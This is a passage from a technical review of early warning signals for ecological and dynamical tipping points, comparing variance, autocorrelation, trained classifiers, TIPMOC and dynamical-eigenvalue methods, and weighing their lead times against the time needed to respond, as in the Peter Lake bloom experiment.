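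*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* separates three kinds of chance-driven shift. No warning is possible before a single large shock. When the noise is strong but constant, simulations gave no consistent warning, although some runs had a weak one. When the noise gradually becomes stronger, variance should rise before the shift because larger disturbances cause larger deviations, but the recovery rate stays the same. Rising variance without rising autocorrelation may therefore be a useful warning, and a test that requires both would miss it.

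Gsell and colleagues suspect that the lakes they studied shifted well before any bifurcation, as *Flickering as an early warning signal* predicts for very noisy systems. They base this on autocorrelation, which was generally low and sometimes negative before the shifts, far from the value of one that theory predicts at the bifurcation.

### Why a real loss of stability can go unnoticed

An indicator can also miss a transition that does involve a loss of stability. In the lakes, infrequent sampling was another possible cause of the low autocorrelation. The samples were two weeks or a month apart, while algae reproduce within days. When a population rises and falls several times between samples, successive values look unrelated or even alternate between high and low.

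Measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose a population that used to recover 20 per cent of a deviation each generation now recovers only 10 per cent. The true correlation between generations rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the variance almost doubles. If each generation's disturbance has a variance of 1 and counting errors add a variance of 10, the measured variance rises by only 20 per cent. The measured correlation rises from 0.17 to 0.31, which would suggest a population far from any tipping point. Burthe and colleagues cite simulations by Perretti and Munch in which the signals performed poorly with realistic amounts of noise.

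They also cite work by Hastings and Wysham, who found that models with complex dynamics may shift without a signal. In a chaotic population, small deviations grow instead of fading, and the population stays within bounds only because large deviations reverse. There is then no steady recovery that could slow down. The logistic map, a standard textbook model of population growth, is a simple example:

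x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t))

Here *x* is the population as a share of its maximum and *r* is its growth factor. As *r* approaches 4, the population fluctuates over an ever wider range. If *r* exceeds 4 even slightly, the population eventually overshoots its maximum and goes extinct in the next generation. At *r* = 4, the extinction threshold, the correlation between successive generations is exactly zero.

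Recovery can even become faster before a shift. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a slow change in the environment that makes escape from the stable state more likely without slowing recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that this happens when the range of conditions from which the population can recover narrows, rather than when the pull towards the stable state weakens.

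For example, suppose that the distance to the border of the stable state and the height of the barrier against escape both halve. In the simplest model, where the pull is proportional to the deviation, the recovery rate then doubles and the variance halves. Someone relying on the usual indicators would conclude that the population was becoming safer, yet the average wait for a chance escape could fall from a million generations to about a thousand. Treating falling variance as a warning too would catch such cases, but would also raise a false alarm for every population that really was becoming safer. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings argue in *Early warning signals* (2013) that one needs to know more about a new system before choosing which signal to look for.

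The most avoidable misses happen when the monitored quantity barely reflects changes in the direction in which recovery slows. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found that the most common signals can be absent before a collapse in simple ecological models, depending on the direction of the eigenvectors, and concluded that the signals are not universal.

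Negahbani, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, reanalysed a model of this kind with juvenile prey, adult prey and a predator. They found that the number of adult prey does not jump at the bifurcation, so nobody should expect a warning from it. The number of predators does jump, and its fluctuations increased, but only very close to the collapse. This defends the theory, but an ecologist monitoring adult prey would still miss the collapse, and one monitoring the predator would get little warning.

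*Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) proposes a way to find the right quantity to monitor from the data. The method compares every pair of observed states and defines a random walk that usually steps between similar states. Some differences between states disappear after a few steps of this walk, while others persist. The most persistent difference within the current stable state identifies the combination of variables that recovers most slowly, which the observer then monitors.

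The combinations chosen in this way gave strong signals before the tipping point in simple models and in a large simulation of the world's oceans. Lohmann and Gottwald warn that a quantity chosen in advance may show no signal or the opposite signal, so a poor choice can also cause false alarms. They also show that extrapolating growing fluctuations to predict the date of the tipping point requires the right quantity.

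Their data sets typically contained about 10,000 observations, while the longest monthly series in the study of nine lakes had 342. Evolving populations pose a second obstacle, because the method can combine only recorded variables and the direction that matters often involves a type that has not yet arisen.

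## Do trained classifiers and newer statistical tests make fewer errors?

Variance and autocorrelation each reduce a stretch of data to one number, and the user has to decide how large a rise counts as a warning. Trained classifiers derive that rule from examples. Researchers simulate thousands of systems, only some of which tip, and label each time series with its outcome. They then take a neural network, a program with many adjustable weights, and change the weights until its outputs match the labels. Finally, they apply the network to series from systems outside the training set.

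Classifiers have to be trained on simulated data because nobody has thousands of records of real collapses. Close to a bifurcation, a complicated system behaves like one of a few simple equations, called normal forms, so a large collection of simple simulated systems might contain the patterns that appear in lakes or climates.

### The 2021 classifier

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, generated random two-variable systems in which each variable's rate of change was a sum of up to ten terms, such as *x*, *xy* or *y*³, with random coefficients. They then used software to vary the coefficients one at a time and look for three kinds of bifurcation: the fold, as in the fishing example; the Hopf, where a steady state gives way to oscillations; and the transcritical, where two states exchange stability, for example when a predator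 that used to die out becomes able to persist.

For each bifurcation, the researchers ran two noisy simulations, one in which the coefficient moved steadily towards the bifurcation and one, labelled neutral, in which every coefficient stayed fixed. Noise often made a system jump before it reached the bifurcation, so a program located the jump and kept only the 500 or 1,500 points before it. The researchers subtracted a smooth trend from each series and trained the network on 500,000 short series and 200,000 long ones. For a new series, the network gives four probabilities, one for each bifurcation and one for neutral. On simulated series held back from training, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 84 per cent for short series and 88 per cent for long ones.

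The harder test used six systems outside the training set. Three were models of a harvested population, a predator and its prey, and a disease whose spread depends on opinions about vaccination. The other three were real systems, namely Mediterranean sediments that record losses of oxygen, ancient climate shifts, and a heated tube that begins to oscillate loudly. The classifier clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight ROC comparisons. On the climate shifts, it did no better than autocorrelation. When applied to the number of infected people in the disease model, all three methods did little better than chance.

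The tests on real records are weaker evidence than the tests on models. Bury and colleagues chose the records because earlier work had already reported slowing down before the shifts. They had no real sediment or climate records without a shift, so they simulated controls by fitting an autoregressive process to the first fifth of each record. A classifier could therefore do well partly by telling real data from simulated data. Only the heated tube had real controls, which were 20 segments cut from ten runs at constant voltage.

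Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, trained a network to also distinguish catastrophic shifts from smooth ones, a distinction that variance and autocorrelation can't make. Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, built a classifier for the five standard bifurcations of models that advance in steps, which suit populations counted once per generation. They tested it on models from ecology, economics and physiology and on experimental data.

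### Sensitivity to data preparation

A 2022 letter by Dablander and Bury pointed out that the 2021 classifier needs series that have passed through a detrending filter, even if they have no trend. In *Reply to Dablander and Bury*, Bauch and Anand conceded that the network had learned features of the filter as well as features of bifurcations, so it can misclassify a series that any person would call trendless. They compared this to image classifiers that mistake a cat for a dog after a single pixel changes.

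They advise using the same filter in training, testing and application, and using computing capacity to cover a wider variety of bifurcations and noise. This is workable, but a published error rate then applies to the classifier and filter in combination. Du Plessis and colleagues want developers to benchmark classifiers with data prepared in different ways. They add that leaving the trend in might help when a system is far from equilibrium, because the trend then carries information.

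### The newest comparison

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a network called TipPFN on about 3.7 million simulated tasks to estimate how far a system is from its bifurcation, rather than to assign it a label. Before it assesses a new series, TipPFN can take in up to three example series from the same system, with known distances to the bifurcation. The negative cases include series that approach a bifurcation without reaching it and series that move away from one, which makes the test stricter than a comparison with systems at rest.

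The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for groups of test systems, where 0.5 is guesswork.

| Test systems | Rising variance | 2021 classifier | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard bifurcations, as in training | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Five more realistic models nearing a bifurcation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Four models whose environment changes too fast to follow | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
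| Three sets of real data | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Near a bifurcation, the 2021 classifier still beats variance, though by less than in its own tests. It does worse than guessing on shifts caused by rapid environmental change (rate-induced shifts), which its training data did not contain. In a model of Atlantic circulation it scored 0.10, meaning that in about nine out of ten pairs it rated the series that did not tip as the riskier one. A user with no record of past shifts would have no way to know that the classifier was misleading. Training on the right mechanism does not guarantee good predictions. A classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on rate-induced shifts averaged 0.55 on the same four models, only slightly better than guessing.

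Most of TipPFN's advantage outside its training conditions comes from the examples. Without them, it performs close to chance on the last two groups. The gain on real data comes from a single dataset of short records of water-flea populations that went extinct, where two examples raised the score from 0.50 to 0.83. Every method stayed near chance on brain recordings before seizures and on an unstable combustion experiment.

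The comparison is the most useful one of 2026, but it isn't an independent re-test. Several of its authors work for a company that develops such methods. For each method, they used the single setting with the best average score on these same systems. The older classifiers need at least 500 points but received windows of at most 128, which the researchers stretched or padded. TipPFN still led on six of eight systems when the older classifiers got their full input length. On the simulated systems, some of TipPFN's extra variables also responded directly to the changing environment, an advantage the single-series methods lacked.

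In their October 2026 review, Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that classifiers can warn earlier than slowing-down indicators but remain prone to false positives outside their training data. They also find it unclear what a tipping probability of 1 means long before a shift, when the environment could still change course. Hirose and Sawada (2026), in *Data-driven sequential analysis of tipping in high-dimensional complex systems*, conclude that a warning method should need no training. They reconstruct the full state of a system from sparse observations, link similar states into a network, and track an entropy that rises when the states spread out in more directions. The reconstruction avoids training but requires at least partial knowledge of the system's equations, which is also a demanding input.

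### Testing the shape of the rise in variance

Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, returns to plain variance but tests how it rises. Near a bifurcation, variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. At a fold, the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance, so variance doubles once the system has covered three quarters of the way. At a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation the recovery rate falls in proportion to the distance, and variance doubles at the halfway point. In both cases the rise keeps accelerating and, in theory, becomes infinite at the tipping point:

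V(u) = A(u_c − u)^(−γ) + B

Here *u* is the environmental condition, u_c is the tipping point and γ is the exponent, which is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for the others. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, calculates the variance from 100 measurements at each value of *u*. From the eighth value onwards, it fits both this curve and a straight line to all the variances so far, then compares the fits using a score that penalises the curve for its extra parameters. If the curve scores better by at least 10 points at three consecutive values of *u*, TIPMOC raises an alarm and reports the fitted u_c as the estimated tipping point.

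Masuda ran each system 100 times. In the table, an estimate counts as close if it misses the true tipping point by at most a tenth of that point's distance from the starting condition. In coloured noise, each disturbance resembles the one before.

| System | Type of change | Alarm raised | Estimates that were close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-well, white noise | fold | 100% | 70% |
| Double-well, irregular steps in *u* | fold | 93% | 59% |
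| Double-well, irregular steps and coloured noise | fold | 99% | 32% |
| Over-harvesting | fold | 99% | 91% |
| Harvesting with linear grazing | transcritical | 96% | 59% |
| Consumer and resource | Hopf | 100% | 21% |
| Network of 100 mutually helpful species | mass extinction | 99% | 55% |
| Random process with steadily rising variance | none | 0% | |
| Over-harvesting with a smooth response | none | 0% | |

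The type of bifurcation and the type of noise hardly affect detection, but both affect the estimated location of the tipping point. When alarms came early in the double-well system, the estimated tipping point was usually well short of the true one. Under coloured noise, the estimates averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with a true value of 3.1.

The absence of false alarms is impressive because a rule based on the trend would have failed badly on the random process with rising variance. Kendall's τ averaged 0.87 there, higher than in any of the systems that did tip. But zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. The variance in that process also rises in a straight line, which is the alternative that TIPMOC considers. Other harmless rises are curved. In the two equations for lopsided interactions by Troude and colleagues, the variance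 of the responding group grows with the square of κ although the system comes no closer to a bifurcation. A curve with four parameters would fit that rise better than a line, and TIPMOC might well raise a false alarm.

The method also needs a lot of data. Fifty conditions with 100 measurements each make 5,000 observations, far more than any plankton series in the nine-lake study. Masuda did not apply it to real data because there is limited experimental evidence that variance diverges near real tipping points. Masuda also notes that there are few comparisons between the modern methods.

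### An eigenvalue with a built-in threshold

Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions*, estimate the largest eigenvalue from a single time series. Unlike variance, this eigenvalue can be interpreted without a baseline, because in a model that advances in steps, deviations shrink if its absolute value is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

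The dynamical eigenvalue method treats the last few values of the series as the system's current state. A theorem justifies this by showing that delayed copies of one variable can stand in for unrecorded variables. The method then fits a linear rule that predicts the next state from similar past states. The rule's matrix approximates the stability matrix, and the indicator, called the dynamical eigenvalue, is the eigenvalue of the rule's matrix with the largest magnitude.

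For a population that returns smoothly to its average, the eigenvalue is nearly the same as the correlation between successive values. The two differ when the population oscillates. If it cycles every six generations, the correlation between successive generations is only about 0.5 at the tipping point, while the eigenvalue has size 1. The eigenvalue also indicates what kind of change is coming. It approaches +1 before a fold, −1 before a population starts to alternate between high and low, and a complex number of size 1 before other cycles.

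In three simulated models, the estimate rose to 1 at the bifurcation. Grziwotz and colleagues then analysed five real transitions. The table shows the estimate from the last 300 data points before each one.

| Record | Dynamical eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria under increasing light stress | 0.99 |
| Onset of the voice in a laboratory experiment | 0.99 |
| Energy supply in plant tissue running out of oxygen | 1.01 |
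| Carbonate in sediments from the end of a greenhouse climate | 0.91 |
| Power grid before the 1996 blackouts in western North America | 0.99 |

These values are close to the theory, but an alarm set at exactly 1 would have detected only the plant tissue transition. A threshold of 0.9 would have detected all five, but the observer would again have to choose the threshold. A population that recovers 5 per cent of any deviation per generation always has an eigenvalue of 0.95 and may be safe. Values below 1 also depend on how often the observer measures, as autocorrelation does.

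All five records ended in a transition, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate. Pure noise has an eigenvalue of zero, so noise lowers the estimate, and a noisy system can tip while its estimate is still well below 1. Grziwotz and colleagues suggest checking how well the fitted rule predicts the next value and using a more cautious threshold when it predicts badly. Other work has taken up the approach, including *Predicting instabilities in transient landforms and interconnected ecosystems*. Sevinchan and colleagues also use eigenvalue estimates to mark when some of their real systems tipped, so the agreement between the two methods is partly a check of one indicator against another.

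### What to expect when a mutant starts the transition

None of these tests involved a transition started by a new mutant. The simulated systems all have a fixed set of variables, present from the start. Du Plessis and colleagues list the assumptions behind slowing-down warnings, and the first is that the system passes slowly through a bifurcation under a consistent environmental trend. A Tangled Nature community in a constant environment has no such trend and does not pass slowly through a bifurcation.

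Bury and colleagues labelled a training series neutral when all its parameters stayed fixed, as they do during a quiet period. A perfectly trained classifier should therefore label the period neutral until the mutant arrives. TIPMOC would find a flat variance, which a straight line fits well. Both methods should give few false alarms but miss nearly every mutant-driven transition.

These methods would have little time to correct an earlier error once the newcomer C appears, because the transition in the three-type example starts only twelve steps later. Twelve points are a small part of the 300 that Grziwotz and colleagues use or the 500 that the 2021 classifier takes as input, and a filter might remove some of the residents' decline as a trend. The dynamical eigenvalue of the residents would be 0.5 in that example, because exchanges between A and B halve at each step. The theorem about delayed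 copies doesn't help before C arrives, because a type that does not yet exist does not affect the residents' numbers.

If calculated for C's own share, the eigenvalue would be about 1.2 from the start, so it would exceed the threshold immediately, without the gradual approach that gives early warning in other cases. But this eigenvalue is just another form of C's growth rate, so, like the newcomer rule, it would raise false alarms for the many mutants that grow at first and later fail.

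The newer methods could plausibly help with two kinds of evolutionary transition. One is the replacement of specialists by a generalist in the model of Barkan and Wang, provided that generalists keep arriving. The generalists' growth rate then passes slowly through zero, as in a transcritical bifurcation. With one arrival per generation and a death rate of 1, the variance of their numbers is 1/(0.2 − κ)², where κ is the migration rate, so it rises from 100 at κ = 0.10 to 10,000 at κ = 0.19. This rise is steeper than Masuda's theory predicts, because births and deaths add more noise as numbers grow, and TIPMOC could accommodate it by fitting a larger exponent. However, fluctuations at κ = 0.19 last about 100 generations, so 100 yearly counts of an annual species would cover barely one fluctuation and give a very poor estimate of the variance.

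The other is the roughly 17 per cent of Tangled Nature transitions in which the population left along a weakly stable direction. Recovery there is slow but may not become slower, in which case methods that look for a trend would find nothing. The dynamical eigenvalue measures how slow recovery is, and could stay close to 1 throughout. That would mark the community as vulnerable but not show when the transition would come.

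Researchers could also train a classifier on simulated communities in which some mutants take over and others fail. It would need the counts of rare types as input and many failed mutants among its negative cases. TipPFN could use a long-running population's own past transitions as examples, but these may not resemble the next one closely enough to help. Each metastable state has a new set of types with new interactions, and Sevinchan and colleagues found that examples from a different random version of the same system lowered accuracy.

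## How long before a shift do the warnings come, and is it long enough to act?

When a mutant starts a transition, the lead time depends on how fast the mutant grows. The calculation is the same as for a departure from a saddle, but with growth counted in steps. If the deviation along the unstable direction has size *A* at the alarm and size *T* at the start of the transition, and grows by a share λ in each step, the lead time is

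t = ln(T/A) / ln(1 + λ)

In the three-type example, the alarm threshold is 0.01, the transition starts at 0.05 and the newcomer C grows by 20 per cent per step. The lead time is therefore ln 5 / ln 1.2, or about nine steps, which matches the step-by-step calculation. The lead time would be 33 steps if C grew by 5 per cent per step, and only four if it grew by 50 per cent.

No indicator of this kind can warn before the mutant arrives, because until then the mutant has no share to grow and no effect on the residents' numbers. In the three-type example, the longest possible lead time is therefore 12 steps, the time between C's arrival and the start of the transition. Someone who knew all the interactions could estimate how often a dangerous mutant becomes established. If that happens once in 1,000 generations on average, the chance that it will happen within the next ten is about 1 per cent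 throughout the quiet period, so an alarm for those ten generations would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

### The price of an earlier alarm

Halving the alarm threshold adds ln 2 / ln(1 + λ) steps of warning, or 3.8 steps in the example. In the replicator model this adds almost no false alarms, because favoured strategies rarely fail. In the Tangled Nature model many favoured mutants die out while they are rare, so a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

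The table shows the trade-off for a mutant that reproduces on 80 per cent of its turns, using the parameters of Diaz-Ruelas and colleagues. The mutant's population grows by about 31 per cent per generation. The transition starts when the deviation reaches 150 individuals.

| Alarm threshold (members) | Lead time (generations) | Mutants that die out after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 33% |
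| 10 | 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.1% |

Each halving of the threshold buys 2.6 generations, but going from 10 members to 5 triples the share of failures.

### Measured lead times of the overlap indicator

With an alarm threshold of 20 in the Tangled Nature model, Piovani and colleagues found that Q gave between two and five generations of warning in more than half of cases. In the replicator model, with a threshold of 0.01, the warning came tens of steps ahead. (The text says "tenths", but the next sentence speaks of many cycles of updates before the transition.)

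By the formula, a lead time of 20 to 50 steps in the replicator model implies that the deviation grew by about 3 to 8 per cent per step, so the typical invader had only a modest advantage. In the Tangled Nature model, if the parameters of Diaz-Ruelas and colleagues apply, even a mutant that reproduces at every opportunity would need 3.4 generations to grow from 20 individuals to 150. The measured lead times are close to this minimum, which suggests that very strong invaders cause many of the model's transitions.

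Some lead times were shorter than 3.4 generations, probably because ordinary fluctuations among the residents had already moved the population part of the way. If those fluctuations amount to 100 individuals perpendicular to the unstable direction, the total distance passes 150 when the deviation along the unstable direction is only 112, which the fastest mutant reaches in 2.9 generations.

These figures cover only the transitions that Q caught. If Q missed 14 per cent of transitions, "more than half" of those it caught could be little more than 43 per cent of all transitions. Piovani and colleagues also calculate the lead time as an absolute difference, so an alarm two generations late would count the same as one two generations early. They describe the alarms as coming before the transitions, but do not say whether they excluded late ones.

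They regard even a few generations as strong forecasting power, because one generation in the model consists of many individual births and deaths. In a population of 1,000, five generations are 12,500 time steps. But the actual time available to intervene depends on the species. Two to five generations last between one and two and a half hours for bacteria that divide every half hour, and 60 to 150 years for a tree with a generation of 30 years.

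### Lead times of the slow-recovery signals

Indicators based on slow recovery can give longer warnings, because an environment may deteriorate for a long time before a population collapses. In the experiment with starved *Didinium*, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports alarms up to 16 days before the tipping point at the lower threshold and 11 days at the higher one. Clements and Ozgul equate ten days with about 20 generations, so these lead times are roughly 32 and 22 generations.

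The 16-day lead time came with false alarms in more than half of the control populations, and some of the early alarms may have been luck. The researchers began cutting the food supply on day 18, so in any population that tipped before day 34, an alarm 16 days ahead would have gone off before the cuts began. However, they measured the lead time up to the point where the population could no longer replace itself, and extinction came later. Feeding the survivors again might still have saved them after that point, so the time available for action was probably longer than the measured lead time.

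Drake and Griffen (2010) studied water fleas in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*. Four indicators all showed signs of the approaching collapse as early as 110 days (about eight generations) beforehand. This is the earliest warning, not a typical one. The signals were harder to read without reference populations in a stable environment, because the deteriorating populations were still settling down when the experiment began. A manager of a wild population would usually have no such reference.

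| Setting | Alarm | Lead time | In generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled Nature model | Q above 20 | more than half of caught cases within the range | 2–5 |
| Replicator model | Q above 0.01 | tens of steps | not defined |
| *Didinium*, lower threshold | combined indicators | up to 16 days | about 32 |
| *Didinium*, higher threshold | combined indicators | up to 11 days | about 22 |
| Water fleas | four indicators | up to 110 days | about 8 |

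The table doesn't show that slow-recovery signals are better than Q, because the two kinds of indicator were tested on different transitions. In the laboratory experiments, the researchers chose how fast conditions worsened, and a slower decline leaves more time for a warning. In the Tangled Nature model, the mutant's growth rate determines how fast the transition happens.

Field records seem to give the longest warnings, but many of the trends in them are present from the start of monitoring and so can't indicate when a shift will come. Gsell and colleagues shortened their lake records one year at a time and recalculated the indicators to see how early each trend appeared. In the 14 records with at least one expected signal, which is about as many as chance would produce, the signal was visible between one and more than ten years before the shift. But 17 of the 36 trends in the expected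 direction were already present in the shortest record they analysed, which covered three years.

### How much time a response needs

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, used a model of a fishery that can shift abruptly to a different state to test whether warnings leave enough time to respond. According to UW–Madison, their test case was northern Wisconsin's sport fishery. In one version of the model, angling drives the shift, and managers can restrict angling quickly. In the other, the cause is shoreline development, which managers can reverse only gradually.

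If managers could cut angling fast, they could avert a shift already under way, but with shoreline development they had to act substantially earlier. The indicators rose sharply only once a shift had begun, which was often too late. Biggs and colleagues therefore recommend watching for a critical level of an indicator instead of a large change in it. They propose using the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, and try to tie its critical value to the point where the system switches to another state.

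Variance rises slowly at first and then steeply as a population approaches a fold. If a steadily rising pressure would reach the tipping point after 100 years, the variance doubles by year 75 and triples by year 89, but becomes ten times as large only in year 99. Waiting for a tenfold increase therefore leaves one year to act, whereas reacting to a doubling leaves 25 years, though a doubling is much harder to distinguish from chance.

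Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, compared the warning needed with the warning available in a model of a lake that turns from clear to murky when phosphorus accumulates and the sediment begins to release its own store. They used indicators based on the spikes in the water's phosphorus that this release causes. In one scenario, the extra phosphorus comes from an industrial pipe, which managers can shut. In the other, it comes from farm soil, which keeps leaking phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it.

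They also varied the response. The slow one starts after ten years and takes another 50 to halve the inputs, while the fast one starts at once and stops all inputs within two years.

| Source of phosphorus | Response | Warning needed to prevent the shift | Warning from the best indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pipe | slow | 30 years | up to 40 years |
| Farm soil | fast | at least 35 years | up to 5 years |
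| Farm soil | slow | at least 70 years | up to 5 years |

The warning comes early enough for even slow managers to act on the pipe, but for farm soil the best indicators come 30 years too late for even the fastest possible response. Much of that gap is due to the soil's delay, and its varying runoff also makes the signal harder to detect.

The figures in the last column depend on how many mistakes are tolerated. Contamin and Ellison score each alarm rule by adding the percentage of runs with a premature alarm to five times the percentage with a late one, and the figures are those for which this score stays below about 30. A rule could reach that limit with 30 per cent premature alarms and no late ones, or with 6 per cent late alarms and no premature ones. Someone who minded premature alarms less could choose a more sensitive rule and get more warning.

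In a further test, managers could control industrial inputs but not farm inputs. Detecting the danger much more than 60 years ahead brought no extra benefit. With less warning than that, the risk of a shift rose steeply, and with about 30 years' warning a shift was almost certain. Extra lead time therefore helps only until there is enough time to respond.

A warning that comes too late to prevent a shift can still be useful, because the model lake returned to its clear state sooner when managers acted sooner. This matters because Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that some ecological collapses may be difficult or impossible to reverse on the timescales managers work with.

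### A lake where people acted on the alarm

*Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017) describes a 2015 test in which researchers gradually added nutrients to a lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, microbes that can turn a lake green and toxic. They planned to stop adding nutrients as soon as the warning indicators crossed limits fixed in advance. For comparison, they monitored one lake that received no nutrients and another that received them continuously.

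According to *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019), experimenters began fertilising Peter Lake in Michigan on 1 June and stopped on 29 June because the warning signals had appeared. Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH then fell quickly to levels similar to those in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that continued to receive nutrients. Michael Pace, who led the study, said the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai, 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*).

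The experiment shows that an alarm can come early enough to act on. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the experimenters supplied the nutrients themselves and could stop within a day. They needed almost no time to decide, and no farm soil kept adding nutrients to the lake afterwards. Pace limits the claim to lakes where people can quickly reduce nutrients or treat the algae, and says it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

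A successful response also makes it harder to judge the alarm. If no bloom appears after someone has acted, the lake may or may not have been in danger, because stopping the nutrients would presumably have lowered the algae in either case. The lake that bloomed under continued enrichment is the best evidence that the danger was real, but it was a different lake. One alarm in one lake can't give an error rate either.

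Two weeks of warning would be useless to someone who samples once a month, so frequent measurement was essential. Batt and colleagues analysed sensor readings taken every five minutes, which gives about 8,000 over the 28 days of fertilisation, compared with two or three from fortnightly sampling. Autocorrelation followed a similar course in the raw readings and in coarser averages. Managers can therefore choose the interval fairly freely, as long as they collect enough readings before they have to decide. In the simulated lake, autocorrelation rose exponentially towards the bloom, with much of the increase again coming near the end.

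### What it would take to stop a mutant

In Peter Lake, the response was to remove the cause. A mutant-driven transition in a constant environment has no outside cause to remove, so a response has to reduce the mutant's numbers or its growth rate. If the response takes *R* steps to start working, the alarm has to go off while the deviation is still smaller than

T / (1 + λ)^R

In the three-type example, a response that takes five steps requires an alarm threshold of 0.020 or less, so the usual 0.01 is low enough. A response that takes 12 steps requires a threshold below 0.0056. Q is already 0.006 when C arrives, so the alarm would have to go off before C exists, and no threshold can give that much warning.

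Partial measures delay the transition. Removing half of the C individuals delays it by 3.8 steps. Reducing C's growth rate from 20 to 10 per cent per step when the alarm is raised extends the remaining time from nine steps to 17. Removing a sixth of the C individuals in every step would hold their number constant.

In Qin's analysis, warnings came 43 to 65 days before the five SARS-CoV-2 takeovers. A measure that took a month to prepare would have been ready in time for all five, but one that took three months would have been too late for any of them. As with Q, these lead times cover only transitions that were detected.

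If a response takes more effort the more mutants there are, an early alarm can be worthwhile despite its false alarms. For the mutant that reproduces on 80 per cent of its turns, an alarm at five members is false a third of the time, so the observer removes an average of about 7.4 individuals for each mutant that would have become established. An alarm at 30 members is almost never false, but the observer removes 30 individuals each time and has less than half as long to do it. This calculation leaves out the effort of searching for such rare individuals, and it depends on knowing which mutants are dangerous. An observer without the interaction strengths would have to remove every mutant type that reached five members, including the harmless ones.
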